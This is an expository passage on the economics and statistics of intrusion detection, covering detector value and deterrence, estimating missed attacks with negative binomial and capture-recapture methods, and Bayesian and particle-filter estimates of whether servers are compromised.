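*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models a firm whose users may misuse its systems. The firm can investigate any user by hand, at a cost. It can also install an intrusion detection system, software that raises an alarm when a user's activity looks suspicious, and use the alarms to decide whom to investigate. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) uses a similar model in which an investigation always reveals the truth.

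In an illustrative version of the later model, an intrusion costs the firm 100, an investigation costs 10, and investigating an intruder saves the firm half of the damage. The firm should therefore investigate a user only if the chance that the user is an intruder is at least 20%. An intruder gains 6 and pays a penalty of 10 if caught, so hacking is attractive only if the chance of being caught is below 60%.

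In equilibrium without a detector, 20% of users hack and the firm investigates 60% of users at random. If fewer users hacked, investigations would not be worth their cost, and if the firm investigated less, more users would hack. The firm loses 20 per user on average.

Now the firm installs a detector. Its operator can make it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu describe this trade-off with a curve on which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate f raised to some power below one. The table uses a power of 0.1 and leaves out what the firm earns from honest users.

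| Detector setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate f | Users who hack | Firm's loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 20% | 20 |
| Few alarms | 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 26.7 |
| Moderate | 60% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Many alarms | 80% | 11% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| Very many alarms | 95% | 60% | 14% | 13.6 |

At the first setting the detector makes the firm worse off, even though it flags half of the intruders and almost no honest users. If the firm investigated only alarms, an intruder would have a 50% chance of being caught, which is too low to deter hacking. The firm would also have to investigate some of the users who raised no alarm. But those users are less likely to be hacking, so investigating them is worthwhile only if more of them hack, and hacking rises to that point.

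In general, the detector helps the firm if its detection rate is at least the intruder's gain divided by the penalty (here, 60%), and harms it otherwise. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu split the detector's value into the benefit of aiming investigations better, which is always positive, and the effect on how many users hack, which can be positive or negative. When that effect is negative, it outweighs the benefit.

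*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, a later article by the 2002 paper's three authors, therefore attributes a detector's positive value to deterrence. In the example, an intruder's chance of being caught is 60% at every setting, with or without the detector, and only the number of people who try to break in changes.

A firm that sets its detector optimally never loses by having it. On the curve in the example, the best setting is a detection rate of 60%, which is just high enough to deter intruders. Setting the rate too low is much worse than setting it too high. At 59% the firm's loss jumps to about 29 per user, while at 65% it is only 0.5. A firm that is unsure what its intruders stand to gain should therefore accept some extra false alarms.

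Cavusoglu and colleagues find a similar asymmetry. Reducing false alarms helps firms that already benefit from the detector more than an equal improvement in detection does, but only better detection increases the number of firms that benefit.

These results fit employees and other identifiable users better than distant intruders. The model requires a penalty larger than the gain from hacking, and an anonymous attacker who is caught may lose only their access and the work they put in. With a smaller penalty, the detection rate must be closer to 100% to deter anyone.

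### When more information hurts

A person deciding alone can't lose by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. This also holds for a defender facing a fixed attack rate. The check with s = 0.8 did worse than blind reimaging only because the defender stopped reimaging blindly and relied on the check instead.

In a game, players may respond to what others know. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with a card that is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses its colour aloud, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, the one who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each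 gets only $2.

Information can also hurt the only player who receives it. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) mentions games in which moving first is an advantage. If the second player can see the first player's move, the first can commit to an aggressive choice and force the second to adapt.

This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can secure its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, and extra information only adds to the strategies a player can choose from, so the payoff it can secure never falls. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) cautions that the usual argument, that a player can simply ignore extra information, does not apply directly, because the opponent may play differently once it knows what the player can see.

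Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the cases in which information harms a player compare two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is informed and one in which everyone knows that it isn't. If both possibilities belong to one larger game, so that what the others know stays the same, the better-informed player can't be worse off. For example, if the firm with the poor detector installed it secretly and 20% of users went on hacking, its loss would fall from 20 to about 16 per user. Its loss rises to 26.7 only once users know about the detector and respond.

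The harm would also disappear if the firm could bind itself to investigate every alarm and slightly more than a fifth of the other users. Nobody would then gain from hacking, and the firm would spend about 2 per user. Without the detector, it would have to investigate more than 60% of users to deter them, at a cost of 6.

Neither FlipIt nor the ten-server game is zero-sum. In FlipIt, the players' shares of time add up to one, but each move also lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. In the ten-server game with a defender that wants availability and an attacker that wants disruption, the payoffs add up to about 125 if both players stay idle and about 142 if the defender reimages a random server every four steps. The zero-sum guarantee therefore does not cover a defender that adds better sensors in these games, and whether the defender gains depends on how an attacker that knows about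 the sensors responds.

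## Estimating how many attacks went unseen

A defender with probe sensors knows how many probes they noticed but not how many they missed. If sensors with probe detection rate d have reported k probes against a server, the simplest estimate of the total is k/d. With three alerts and d = 0.5, the estimate is six probes, three of them unseen.

This estimate doesn't include a margin of error. It is also zero whenever there are no alerts, even if the sensors miss most probes.

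### From alerts to a distribution

If the attacker made N probes and the sensors notice each one independently of the others, the defender sees exactly k of them with probability

C(N, k) · d^k · (1 − d)^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. To reason backwards from k to N, the defender also needs a prior, which states how plausible each N was before any alerts came in. A flat prior treats every N as equally plausible. The defender then weights each N by the formula above and divides by the sum of all the weights, which is 1/d. The probability that the sensors missed m probes is therefore

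P(m missed, given k seen) = C(k + m, k) · d^(k+1) · (1 − d)^m

This is a negative binomial distribution with mean (k + 1)(1 − d)/d. The k alerts divide an attack into k + 1 stretches, one before the first alert and one after each alert. Each stretch contains (1 − d)/d unseen probes on average, and the simple estimate leaves one stretch out.

The table shows estimates based on three alerts. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last column uses the success formula of the ten-server game with a learning constant of 0.05, and assumes the attacker keeps probing even after it succeeds.

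| Probe detection rate d | Missed, simple estimate | Missed on average, flat prior | Range | Chance that at least one probe succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0–5 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0–9 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 16 | 4–33 | 96% |

The same three alerts are compatible with three probes, for which this chance is 26%, and with seven, the average at d = 0.5, for which it is 75%. (The 68% in the table is lower because it averages over every possible number of misses.)

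A flat prior treats a thousand probes as just as plausible as five, which is a strange assumption. A defender could instead use a prior inversely proportional to the total number of probes, and the average total is then exactly k/d. *A Flexible Method of Estimating Luminosity Functions* (2008) gives this version of the distribution for estimating how many astronomical sources a survey missed. With three alerts, the choice between these priors matters much less than the value of d.

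### When alerts reveal nothing about misses

Whether a day with more alerts is likely to have more misses depends on what the defender already knows. Suppose probes arrive as a Poisson process, independently of each other and at a constant average rate, and the defender knows that the rate is eight a day. With d = 0.5, the sensors miss four probes a day on average, whether the day has ten alerts or none.

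To see why, write μ for the expected number of probes. The probability of seeing k and missing m is

e^(−μ) · μ^(k+m)/(k+m)! · C(k+m, k) · d^k · (1 − d)^m

which splits into two factors:

[e^(−dμ) · (dμ)^k/k!] · [e^(−(1−d)μ) · ((1−d)μ)^m/m!]

The first factor does not contain m and the second does not contain k, so the two counts are independent. Assunção and Ferrari prove in *Detection of spatial pattern through independence of thinned processes* that the counts are independent only if the total follows a Poisson distribution, a result they trace to Moran (1952).

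When the total number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean, the number of alerts doesn't change the defender's estimate of how many attacks were missed, because two opposing effects cancel exactly. If the defender knew the exact total, each extra alert would mean one fewer miss. For example, an attacker known to have probed at each of ten steps and set off three alerts must have gone unnoticed seven times. If the defender had little idea of the total, each extra alert would suggest a larger attack and therefore more misses.

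Alerts become informative about misses once the defender is unsure of the rate. Suppose its uncertainty about μ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with mean g/b. For a given mean, a larger b stands for more confidence. As *Bayesian approach to LR assessment in case of rare type match* (2015) notes, mixing Poisson distributions in this way produces a negative binomial one. After k alerts, the average number of missed probes is

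(1 − d)(g + k)/(b + d)

If g = 2 and b = 0.25, the defender still expects eight probes a day but would not be surprised by three or fourteen. With d = 0.5, it should now expect 1.3 missed probes on a day without alerts, 3.3 on a day with three alerts and 8 on a day with ten. As b grows with the mean held at eight, all three figures move towards four. With g = 1 and b close to zero, the formula becomes the flat-prior result.

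### Low attack rate or low detection rate

All of these estimates require the defender to know d, which can't be estimated from alerts alone. If probes arrive as a Poisson process, the distribution of the number of alerts depends only on its mean, dμ, so even a year of alerts would give an accurate estimate of dμ but not of d. For example, an average of three alerts a day is consistent with 4.3 probes a day if d = 0.7, six if d = 0.5 and fifteen if d = 0.2.

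Day-to-day variation in the attack rate does not help a defender separate the number of attacks from the detection rate. *Bayesian inference on beta diversity via feature allocation models* (2026), which studies species missed by field surveys, proves that if a total count is negative binomial, the observed count is too, with the same shape and a mean multiplied by the detection rate. A busy attacker facing poor sensors therefore produces the same pattern of alerts as a less active one facing good sensors.

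A defender can estimate its detection rate by attacking its own servers a known number of times and counting the alerts. With 100 staged attacks, it can measure a rate near 0.5 to within about ten percentage points.

The US Department of Defense ran such a test on a large scale from 1992 onwards. According to GAO's *Defense Information Security*, a 1996 report by the auditors of the US Congress, the department's own staff launched 38,000 attacks on its computers and got in 65% of the time. The targeted organisations detected 988 of the successful attacks, about 4%, and reported only 267. The department estimated from this programme that it might have suffered about 250,000 real attacks in 1995, when its sites officially reported 559.

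The estimate of 250,000 attacks is very rough. If sites reported real attacks as often as staged ones, 559 reports would imply about 80,000 attacks. Reaching 250,000 requires a lower reporting rate, closer to the 1 in 500 in GAO's *Information Security*, which summarizes the findings. Even 80,000 attacks would mean that more than 99% went unreported.

### Comparing two sensors

The defender can also compare two sensors that watch the same servers. Biologists have long counted animals this way, by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch is tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture-recapture, and mentions that software engineers use it to estimate the number of faults in a program.

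Thomas, Clayton and Beresford, in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, apply it to network attacks. Their slides, *1000 days of UDP* (2017), contain a small example. Sensor A sees 160 attacks, sensor B sees 200, and 80 of these are the same attacks. Sensor A therefore saw 80 of B's 200, or 40%. If A also sees 40% of all attacks, its 160 attacks imply a total of 400. In general the estimate is

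(seen by A × seen by B) / seen by both

The two sensors together detected 280 different attacks, so they missed about 120. The comparison also gives each sensor's detection rate, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B.

Thomas and colleagues put the margin of error in this example at 62 attacks, but the margin grows quickly relative to the estimate when counts are small. If one sensor recorded four probes and the other recorded five, with two in common, the estimate would be ten with a margin of almost ten. A defender therefore can't use the method on a single server with a handful of alerts, and has to pool alerts from many servers or over a long period.

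The defender must also be able to tell when two alerts refer to the same attack. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods for two inspectors who have no record of which defects they both found, but the estimates are expected to be less precise than they would be with that record.

The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to detect an attack that B detected than any other attack, but real sensors often miss the same attacks. Suppose that half of the 400 attacks are loud and half are quiet, and that both sensors are much better at detecting the loud ones.

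| | 200 loud attacks | 200 quiet attacks | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by A | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Seen by B | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Seen by both | 112 | 4 | 116 |

Each sensor sees as many attacks as before, but they now have 116 in common instead of 80, so the estimate drops to 276. The defender would conclude that it missed 32 attacks when it missed 156. Adding a thousand attacks that neither sensor could detect would not change the estimate. Sensors with opposite strengths overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

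### Testing the estimates

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) had already used capture-recapture to estimate the number of phishing sites from two lists of reported ones. The work of Thomas and colleagues is unusual because they could check their estimates against the attackers' own records.

Thomas and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker sends requests to many servers on the internet, forging the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers' replies overwhelm the victim with traffic. They ran a network of decoy servers, or honeypots, typically about 65 at a time, and could observe an attack only if the attacker chose to use one of their decoys. By comparing two groups of decoys, they estimated that they had observed between 85% and 97% of attacks on average, depending on the type of server used.

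Thomas and colleagues then obtained leaked logs from Vdos, a website that sold such attacks. The decoys had recorded 91% of its attacks through time servers, close to the estimate of 97%. They had recorded only 2% of its attacks through domain name servers, for which the average estimate was 85%. That average covers only days with enough data for an estimate, and the estimate was low on many of those days. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't count attackers who never use the decoys.

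*SoK* (Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues, 2023) compared the same network of decoys with the records of a company that protects its customers against these attacks. For every type of server, the decoys saw at most 11% of the attacks the company recorded over three months. The company has about a fifth of the market, so its records are incomplete too, but a network that saw nearly all attacks should have seen most of the ones in those records.

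Adding more decoys can reveal few new attacks even when a large group of attacks never reaches any decoy. Earlier researchers had also argued from this pattern that their decoys detected nearly everything. Nawrocki and colleagues found the same pattern, with the ten best decoys accounting for 87% of the time-server attack victims that the whole network detected. More sensitive settings would have found few of the missed victims, because the decoys had recorded no traffic connected with most of them.

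*The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), which compares several such sources, suggests that they often miss the same attacks. It reports that the targets recorded by the security firm Netscout overlapped by 2% to 6% with those of each of four academic monitoring networks, but by 20% with the small set of targets that all four had seen. The sources cover different kinds of attack, which lowers the overlaps, but the difference is what one would expect if some attacks are easy for every source to detect and many others are hard for almost all of them.

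Because these are not break-in attempts and the decoys were not the victims, the percentages do not carry over to probes of a defender's own servers, but the statistical problem is the same.

### Attackers that choose quiet methods

Treating d as a constant also ignores that the attacker can influence it. Nawrocki and colleagues calculate that a typical flood, spread evenly over all 2.3 million time servers open to this abuse, would send only about two requests to each. Their decoy network counts traffic as an attack only if it contains at least five packets, so it would record no attack.

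Suppose an attacker makes ten probes a day and switches from a method with a detection probability of d = 0.7 to one with d = 0.2. Alerts drop from about seven a day to two. A defender who still assumes d = 0.7 would estimate about three probes a day and conclude that the attack was dying down.

Alerts also overrepresent the methods that are easiest to detect. If the attacker divides its probes equally between these two methods, the loud one causes 78% of the alerts. A defender that models its staged attacks on the ones it has noticed will therefore overestimate its detection rate. Staged attacks measure detection only for the methods they use, so they should include methods that the defender rarely or never sees.

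### Acting on the number of alerts

In *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019) model a defender whose strength depends directly on l, the number of attacker moves it has detected. The model also tracks the attacker's progress. The defender learns from each detected move and blocks the next move with probability q(l). They note that skilled attackers can slow the growth of l by revealing less with each move, for instance by using malware that changes its form.

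Valizadeh and van Dijk ask how far an attacker with a limited number of moves can get. If q(l), the share of moves the defender blocks, levels off below 1, the attacker almost always wins. Suppose the defender never learns to block more than 90% of moves, an unblocked move succeeds 10% of the time, and the attacker needs ten successes. By their bound, an attacker with 10,000 moves then has a better than 99.9% chance of winning. If the share of moves that get through instead falls in proportion to 1/l², the attacker's likely progress grows only logarithmically with its number of moves.

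If a defender needs L samples before it can block anything, the attacker makes additional progress roughly in proportion to L. Valizadeh and van Dijk therefore advise defenders to keep L small.

In one version of their model, the defender moves all its resources to new locations once it has detected L moves. This resembles the strategies in the ten-server game in which the defender reimages a server after observing a set number of probes. The defender counts only the probes it detects, so how soon it acts depends on d. An attacker that never stops probing makes L/d probes on average before the defender acts. With L = 3, that is 4.3 probes at d = 0.7, six at d = 0.5 and fifteen at d = 0.2. With a learning constant of 0.05, the chance that the attacker has captured the server by then is 42%, 60% and 92%, respectively.

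A defender with d = 0.2 would have to reimage at the first alert to reduce this chance to 43%, which is about the same as the chance for a defender with d = 0.7 that waits for the third alert. If the attacker stops probing as soon as it captures the server, the third alert may never come.

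## Working out whether a server is compromised

The defender can use an estimate of missed probes to judge how hard an attacker has tried, but not whether the attacker succeeded. For that, the defender needs a belief about how likely the server is to be compromised, which it can update with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

### One alert from a noisy sensor

Suppose a sensor watches how a server behaves and raises an alert for 90% of compromised servers and 5% of clean ones. Before any alert, the defender puts the chance that the server is compromised at 1%.

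Out of 10,000 such servers, 100 are compromised and 90 of those cause an alert. The other 9,900 are clean, but 5% of them, or 495, also cause an alert. Only 90 of the 585 alerts come from compromised servers, so an alert raises the defender's belief that a server is compromised to about 15%. Most people guess a much higher figure because they think about the sensor's accuracy and forget how rare compromises are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

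Repeated updates are easier to calculate with odds. Each alert multiplies the odds of a compromise by 0.9/0.05 = 18. A second alert would bring the belief to 77% and a third to 98% if the sensor's errors are independent. The errors often aren't independent, because a harmless program that sets off the sensor once will probably do so again.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that recognises all of these records needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts are genuine. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector finds only 70% of the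 intrusive records at the lower false alarm rate, 58% of its alerts are still genuine. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems.

Network monitoring at an American supercomputing centre raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, of which about 0.01% were related to successful attacks (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, lists the rarity of real attacks among the main causes of alert fatigue.

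Most of the other alerts at the centre were not errors, though. At least 27% came from failed attacks, which correspond to unsuccessful probes in the server game. Another 49% came from events that the software identified correctly but that had a legitimate explanation. A defender's sensor can therefore be nearly always right about what happened and still provide little information about whether a server is compromised.

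The centre's records also show that alerts can be far from independent. In November 2021 an attacker got in through a misconfigured database, and the incident produced about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of which were the same type. A defender who multiplied the odds of compromise once for each alert would count the same evidence about a thousand times.

### Keeping the belief up to date

A server that was clean an hour ago may have been compromised since, so the defender has to account for new compromises as well as new signals. Let b be the current belief, h the chance that the attacker compromises a clean server during one step, p the chance that the sensor flags a compromised server, and f its false alarm rate. At each step the defender does the following.

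1. Predict. Before looking at the sensor, raise the belief to b′ = b + (1 − b)·h.
2. Update. After an alert, the new belief is p·b′ / (p·b′ + f·(1 − b′)). Without an alert, it is (1 − p)·b′ / ((1 − p)·b′ + (1 − f)·(1 − b′)).
3. Reset. After a reimage, set the belief to zero and start again when the server is back online.

The table uses the same sensor, with a 1% chance of a new compromise per step, and starts from a fresh server.

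| Step | Belief after predicting | Signal | Belief after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | Alert | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | None | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | Alert | 36% |
| 4 | 36% | Alert | 91% |

The defender doesn't have to store the history, because the latest belief contains everything from the past that is needed to compute the next belief. For example, the alert at the third step raises the belief to 36%, more than twice as high as the first alert did, because some suspicion remained after the quiet second step.

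If this sensor stays quiet for a long time, the defender's belief that the server is compromised settles at about 0.1%. Axelsson likewise finds that when a log record raises no alarm, almost certainly nothing is wrong.

### When silence is a bad sign

In the ten-server game, detecting no probes on a server can be a sign that it is compromised, because an attacker normally stops probing a server after capturing it.

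Of the defence rules that Prakash and Wellman proposed, only Control-Threshold counts every observed probe except the last as a failure. As Eghtesad and colleagues describe it, the defender then takes the last probe's chance of success as the probability that the server is compromised. With a learning constant of 0.05, that probability is 29.5% after the seventh probe. This estimate is exactly right immediately after the probe, provided that the defender has seen every probe and the attacker never probes a server it already controls.

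The rule then leaves the figure at 30% until another probe arrives. To see what it misses, suppose that the attacker probes each server it doesn't hold with probability 0.1 per step. If the seventh probe failed, the chance of a quiet step is 0.9. If it succeeded, every step will be quiet. Each quiet step therefore multiplies the odds of a compromise by 1/0.9, and after t of them the belief is

0.295 / (0.295 + 0.705 · 0.9^t)

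This gives 55% after ten quiet steps and 78% after twenty. The odds double about every six and a half steps, even though the defender sees nothing happen.

An estimate that stays frozen between probes can also rank servers in the wrong order. Suppose one server has just received its eighth probe, while another received its fifth twenty steps ago and none since. Control-Threshold gives the first server a 33% probability of being compromised and the second 22%, so it would reimage the first. Accounting for the twenty steps without a probe raises the second server's probability to 70%.

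The Probe-Count-or-Period rule also reimages a probed server once it has gone a set time without another probe, so silence counts as a warning. In simulations with perfect probe detection, Eghtesad and colleagues found that this rule did better than reimaging the most-probed server every four steps. Against an attacker that picks targets at random, the defender's payoff was 89.5 instead of 75.2. The two rules also differ in how often they reimage, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to treating silence as a warning.

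### Silence when the sensors miss probes

Now suppose the defender knows about the seven earlier probes but notices only half of any later ones. A quiet step is then weaker evidence, because a server that is still under attack looks quiet 95% of the time instead of 90%. But an eighth or ninth probe may have succeeded without the defender noticing it.

The defender calculates the belief by tracking several possibilities: the attacker already held the server, the attacker failed and has sent no probe since, the attacker failed and has sent one unseen probe since, and so on. At each step, the defender multiplies the weight of each possibility by the chance of a quiet step and moves some weight to "compromised" to account for unseen probes that succeed. The table splits the result after ten quiet steps by when the attacker got in.

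| Probe detection rate d | Captured by the seventh probe | Captured since, by an unseen probe | Belief after 10 quiet steps | Belief after 20 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 12% | 52% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 17% | 51% | 67% |

The belief after ten steps hardly depends on d. It rises even when the sensors are bad, because attacks may have gone undetected, whereas with good sensors it rises because the lack of detections is itself evidence of compromise. If the sensors had failed completely after the seventh probe, the belief would still have reached 50%, just because the attacker had ten more steps in which to try.

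These figures are for a defender that knows about every earlier probe. A defender with d = 0.5 that has noticed seven probes has probably missed several others, so the latest one is more likely to have succeeded than Control-Threshold assumes. If the latest was the fourteenth, it succeeded with probability 50%.

### The attacker behind the inference

The assumed rate of 0.1 probes per step fits an attacker that holds none of the ten servers and probes one at random each step. If the attacker already held five others, it would probe each remaining server twice as often, and ten quiet steps would raise the defender's belief that a server is compromised to 80%. A defender therefore can't judge a quiet server without considering how many of the others are compromised.

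Eghtesad and colleagues also use an attacker that always probes the most-probed server it doesn't yet hold. When d = 1, the defender can conclude from a single step without a probe on the server that the seventh probe succeeded, since this attacker would have probed it again immediately after a failure. A third attacker stops probing when it holds half of the servers, so if probes stop across the whole network, the defender can infer that at least five servers are compromised.

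Suppose the attacker may also abandon the server for good, with probability 0.2 after each failed probe. Ten quiet steps then raise the defender's belief that the server is compromised to only 47%, and further quiet steps never raise it above 68%, because an abandoned server is as quiet as a captured one.

If an attacker probes servers it already controls as often as the rest, the defender can infer nothing from silence, because silence is equally likely whether or not the server is compromised. A new probe doesn't show that the earlier ones failed, either. After seven probes, the chance that at least one succeeded is 75%, however long the silence that follows.

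A defender that wrongly assumes an ordinary attacker can badly underestimate the chance that a server is compromised. After seven probes and twenty quiet steps, it puts that chance at 78%. If an eighth probe then arrives, it concludes that the first seven failed and lowers its estimate to 33%, when the correct figure against this attacker is 83%. If the eighth probe is a decoy, sending it lowers the attacker's payoff in the baseline game by 0.2 on a scale that runs to 100.

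The defender can partly protect itself by allowing for both kinds of attacker. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the kind that keeps probing servers it has already compromised. An ordinary attacker makes a seventh probe only if the first six fail, which happens 35% of the time, so a long run of probes is a sign of the other kind. After the seventh probe, the defender raises the probability of that kind to 24%. It then puts the chance that the server is compromised at 41%, instead of the 30% it would reach by considering only ordinary attackers.

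A second sensor that detects signs of a compromise helps more. Suppose it catches a compromised server in 10% of steps and never raises a false alarm. Against the ordinary attacker with d = 1, a step without an alarm multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.9, while a step without probes multiplies them by 1/0.9. The two effects cancel, so the defender's belief stays at 30% however long the silence lasts. With a higher detection rate, silence would lower that belief.

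Whether a defender should worry about a server that produces few alerts depends on whether attackers set off more alerts before they get in or afterwards. In the database incident that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, nearly all the alerts came from the captured server, which the attacker used to scan other machines and guess passwords. But four of the eleven successful attacks in their four years of data were undetectable from the network alerts, so a defender relying on those alerts alone would have seen nothing wrong.

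### When compromises spread

The servers in the game are independent, but on most networks an attacker can use one captured machine to reach the next. In *Tractable Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networks*, Collins, Paarporn and colleagues (2026) model this movement on a network of n computers, each either compromised or clean, linked by the connections that the network's security policy permits.

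At each step, a compromised computer takes over a clean neighbour with a probability that depends on the link between them. If a clean computer has two compromised neighbours and each link has a probability of 0.6, its chance of being compromised in that step is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The defender may clean any set of computers at each step, but each cleaning fails with some probability. If that probability is 0.1, cleaning this computer during the same step reduces its chance of ending up compromised to 8.4%. Every computer also has a sensor, which sometimes misses a compromise and sometimes flags a clean computer.

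These sensors report on the state of a computer, so the absence of an alert always makes a compromise seem less likely here. The attack spreads like a disease, and the attacker doesn't learn from failures or choose its targets. The problem is difficult because of the number of combinations.

If the computers were independent, the defender could keep a separate belief about each one, but an attack that spreads makes their states dependent. Suppose that computer A is compromised with probability 50%, B is clean, and an attack crosses from A to B with probability 60%. One step later, B is compromised with probability 30%, and only if A is too. If B's sensor, which is right 80% of the time whether or not B is compromised, now raises an alert, the belief that B is compromised rises to 63%. The belief that A is compromised should also rise, from 50% to 74%, even without a reading from A's own sensor,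 but it wouldn't if the defender tracked the two computers separately.

An exact belief assigns a probability to each of the 2^n possible combinations of compromised and clean computers, where n is the number of computers. That is 256 combinations for eight computers and more than a billion for thirty. The prediction step is harder still, because it needs the probability of moving from each combination to every other. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (Collins, Gherna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exact method took hours with just 14 computers.

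### The shortcut and its errors

Both papers simplify the problem by having the defender store only one belief per computer and treat the computers as independent at every step. The justification is that, of all the joint distributions consistent with those beliefs, the independent one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out. Choosing it avoids assuming connections between computers that the defender has no record of.

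The calculation is then the predict-and-update recursion again, except that h, the chance of a new compromise, now comes from the neighbours. For a computer that the defender leaves alone, it is

h = 1 − (1 − ρ₁P₁)·(1 − ρ₂P₂)·…

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the beliefs about its neighbours and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the probabilities of the links from them. The work grows with the number of links, so a network of several hundred computers is no problem.

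The 2025 paper proves that the prediction gives each computer's exact probability if the computers are independent at the start of the step, and that the sensor update is exact if they are still independent after the prediction. Usually they are not, because the spread has made their states depend on each other. Nobody has proved a limit on how large the error can become.

In simulations of networks with five to ten computers, Collins and colleagues found that the shortcut identified the state of almost as many computers correctly as the exact method did. On rings of up to 300 computers, where they couldn't run the exact method, the shortcut was right about 93% of the time, but a defender that called every computer clean would have been right about 99% of the time. The attack starts at a single machine and crosses each link with probability 0.1 per step, so it reaches at most about four computers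 on average in a 20-step run. This is the base-rate problem again, and for large networks, knowing how many compromised machines the method finds would be more useful to a defender than knowing its overall accuracy.

The 2026 paper instead tests how well the shortcut predicts the value of a cleaning plan. A plan lists which computers to clean at each step, and it loses value for every compromised computer and every cleaning. The test used 1,000 random plans, each a few steps long, on a network of eight computers.

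Collins and colleagues started each test with a 50% belief that any given computer was compromised, but they varied how the computers' states were related. The states were independent at one extreme, while at the other, either all the even-numbered computers or all the odd-numbered ones were compromised, with equal probability. The shortcut can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the individual beliefs, which are the same in each.

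When the computers started out independent, the errors were small and the shortcut always made plans look slightly worse than they were. Collins and colleagues call the cause "entropy drift" because the true distribution moves away from independence as the attack spreads. With the odd-or-even start, the errors were much larger and nearly always made plans look too good.

The direction of the errors makes sense given where an attack can still spread. Suppose computers A and B are each compromised with probability 0.5, and an attack crosses the link from A to B with probability 0.6.

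| True situation | Chance that B is compromised one step later |
|---|---|
| Both compromised or both clean | 50% |
| Independent (what the shortcut assumes) | 65% |
| Exactly one compromised | 80% |

An attack that spreads from neighbour to neighbour leaves clusters of compromised machines with few clean neighbours left to infect, so the shortcut overestimates the spread. Seven of the network's eight links join an odd-numbered computer to an even-numbered one, so in the odd-or-even start nearly every compromised machine with an outgoing link has a clean target, and the shortcut underestimates the spread.

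To choose between plans, a defender only needs to know which is better. Collins and colleagues tested whether the shortcut ranks plans correctly by comparing every pair of plans on 100 random networks of three computers. It put at most about 2.5% of the pairs in the wrong order. This is encouraging, but three computers have only eight combinations of compromised and uncompromised machines, and the plans were fixed in advance and did not react to later alerts. Collins and colleagues expect larger errors in sparse, irregular networks, and a strict security policy that permits few connections produces such networks.

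### Sampling possible states

Particle filtering accounts for the connections between computers without listing every combination of compromised and clean machines. A particle is one complete guess about the network, such as "servers 2 and 5 are compromised and the rest are clean". The defender keeps many of these guesses, and its belief that a server is compromised is the share of guesses in which that server is compromised.

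*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a defender that restarts servers from a clean image. Commonly, such a filter moves every particle forward one step by simulating the attack at random. The defender then weights each particle by how well it fits the latest alerts and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so guesses that fit the evidence become more common and the others disappear. In the example with A and B, an alert on B increases the weight of the particles in which B is compromised. A is also compromised in all of those particles, so the belief that A is compromised rises, as it should.

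The estimate approaches the exact belief as the number of particles grows, so the defender can choose how much computing time to use for greater accuracy. With 1,000 independent particles, a belief of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate is less reliable for rare situations. A combination with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from a set of 1,000 particles about nine times in ten, and no alert can raise its estimated probability above zero until a particle moves into it.

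Hammar and colleagues tested the filter on CAGE-2, a simulated network that researchers use to compare automated defenders. It has more than 10^47 states, too many even for this method, so they estimated beliefs about only the attacker's location, its target and the state of the decoys. They then gave these estimates to existing defence programs that had acted on the latest observation alone. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that had performed poorly, improved most. Its average penalty fell from 280 to 119, though results varied widely between runs. Two similar methods improved by 4% and 12%. The best existing program barely improved, from 13.7 to 13.3.

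The filter also needs a realistic model of the alerts. Hammar and colleagues built one by attacking eight servers of their own over more than 24,000 steps of 30 seconds each and counting the alerts. When they later started extra background programs on the servers, the pattern of alerts changed. The penalty for a PPO defender trained on the old pattern rose from about 20 to 50, while the penalty for their own method, with an updated model, stayed at about 21.

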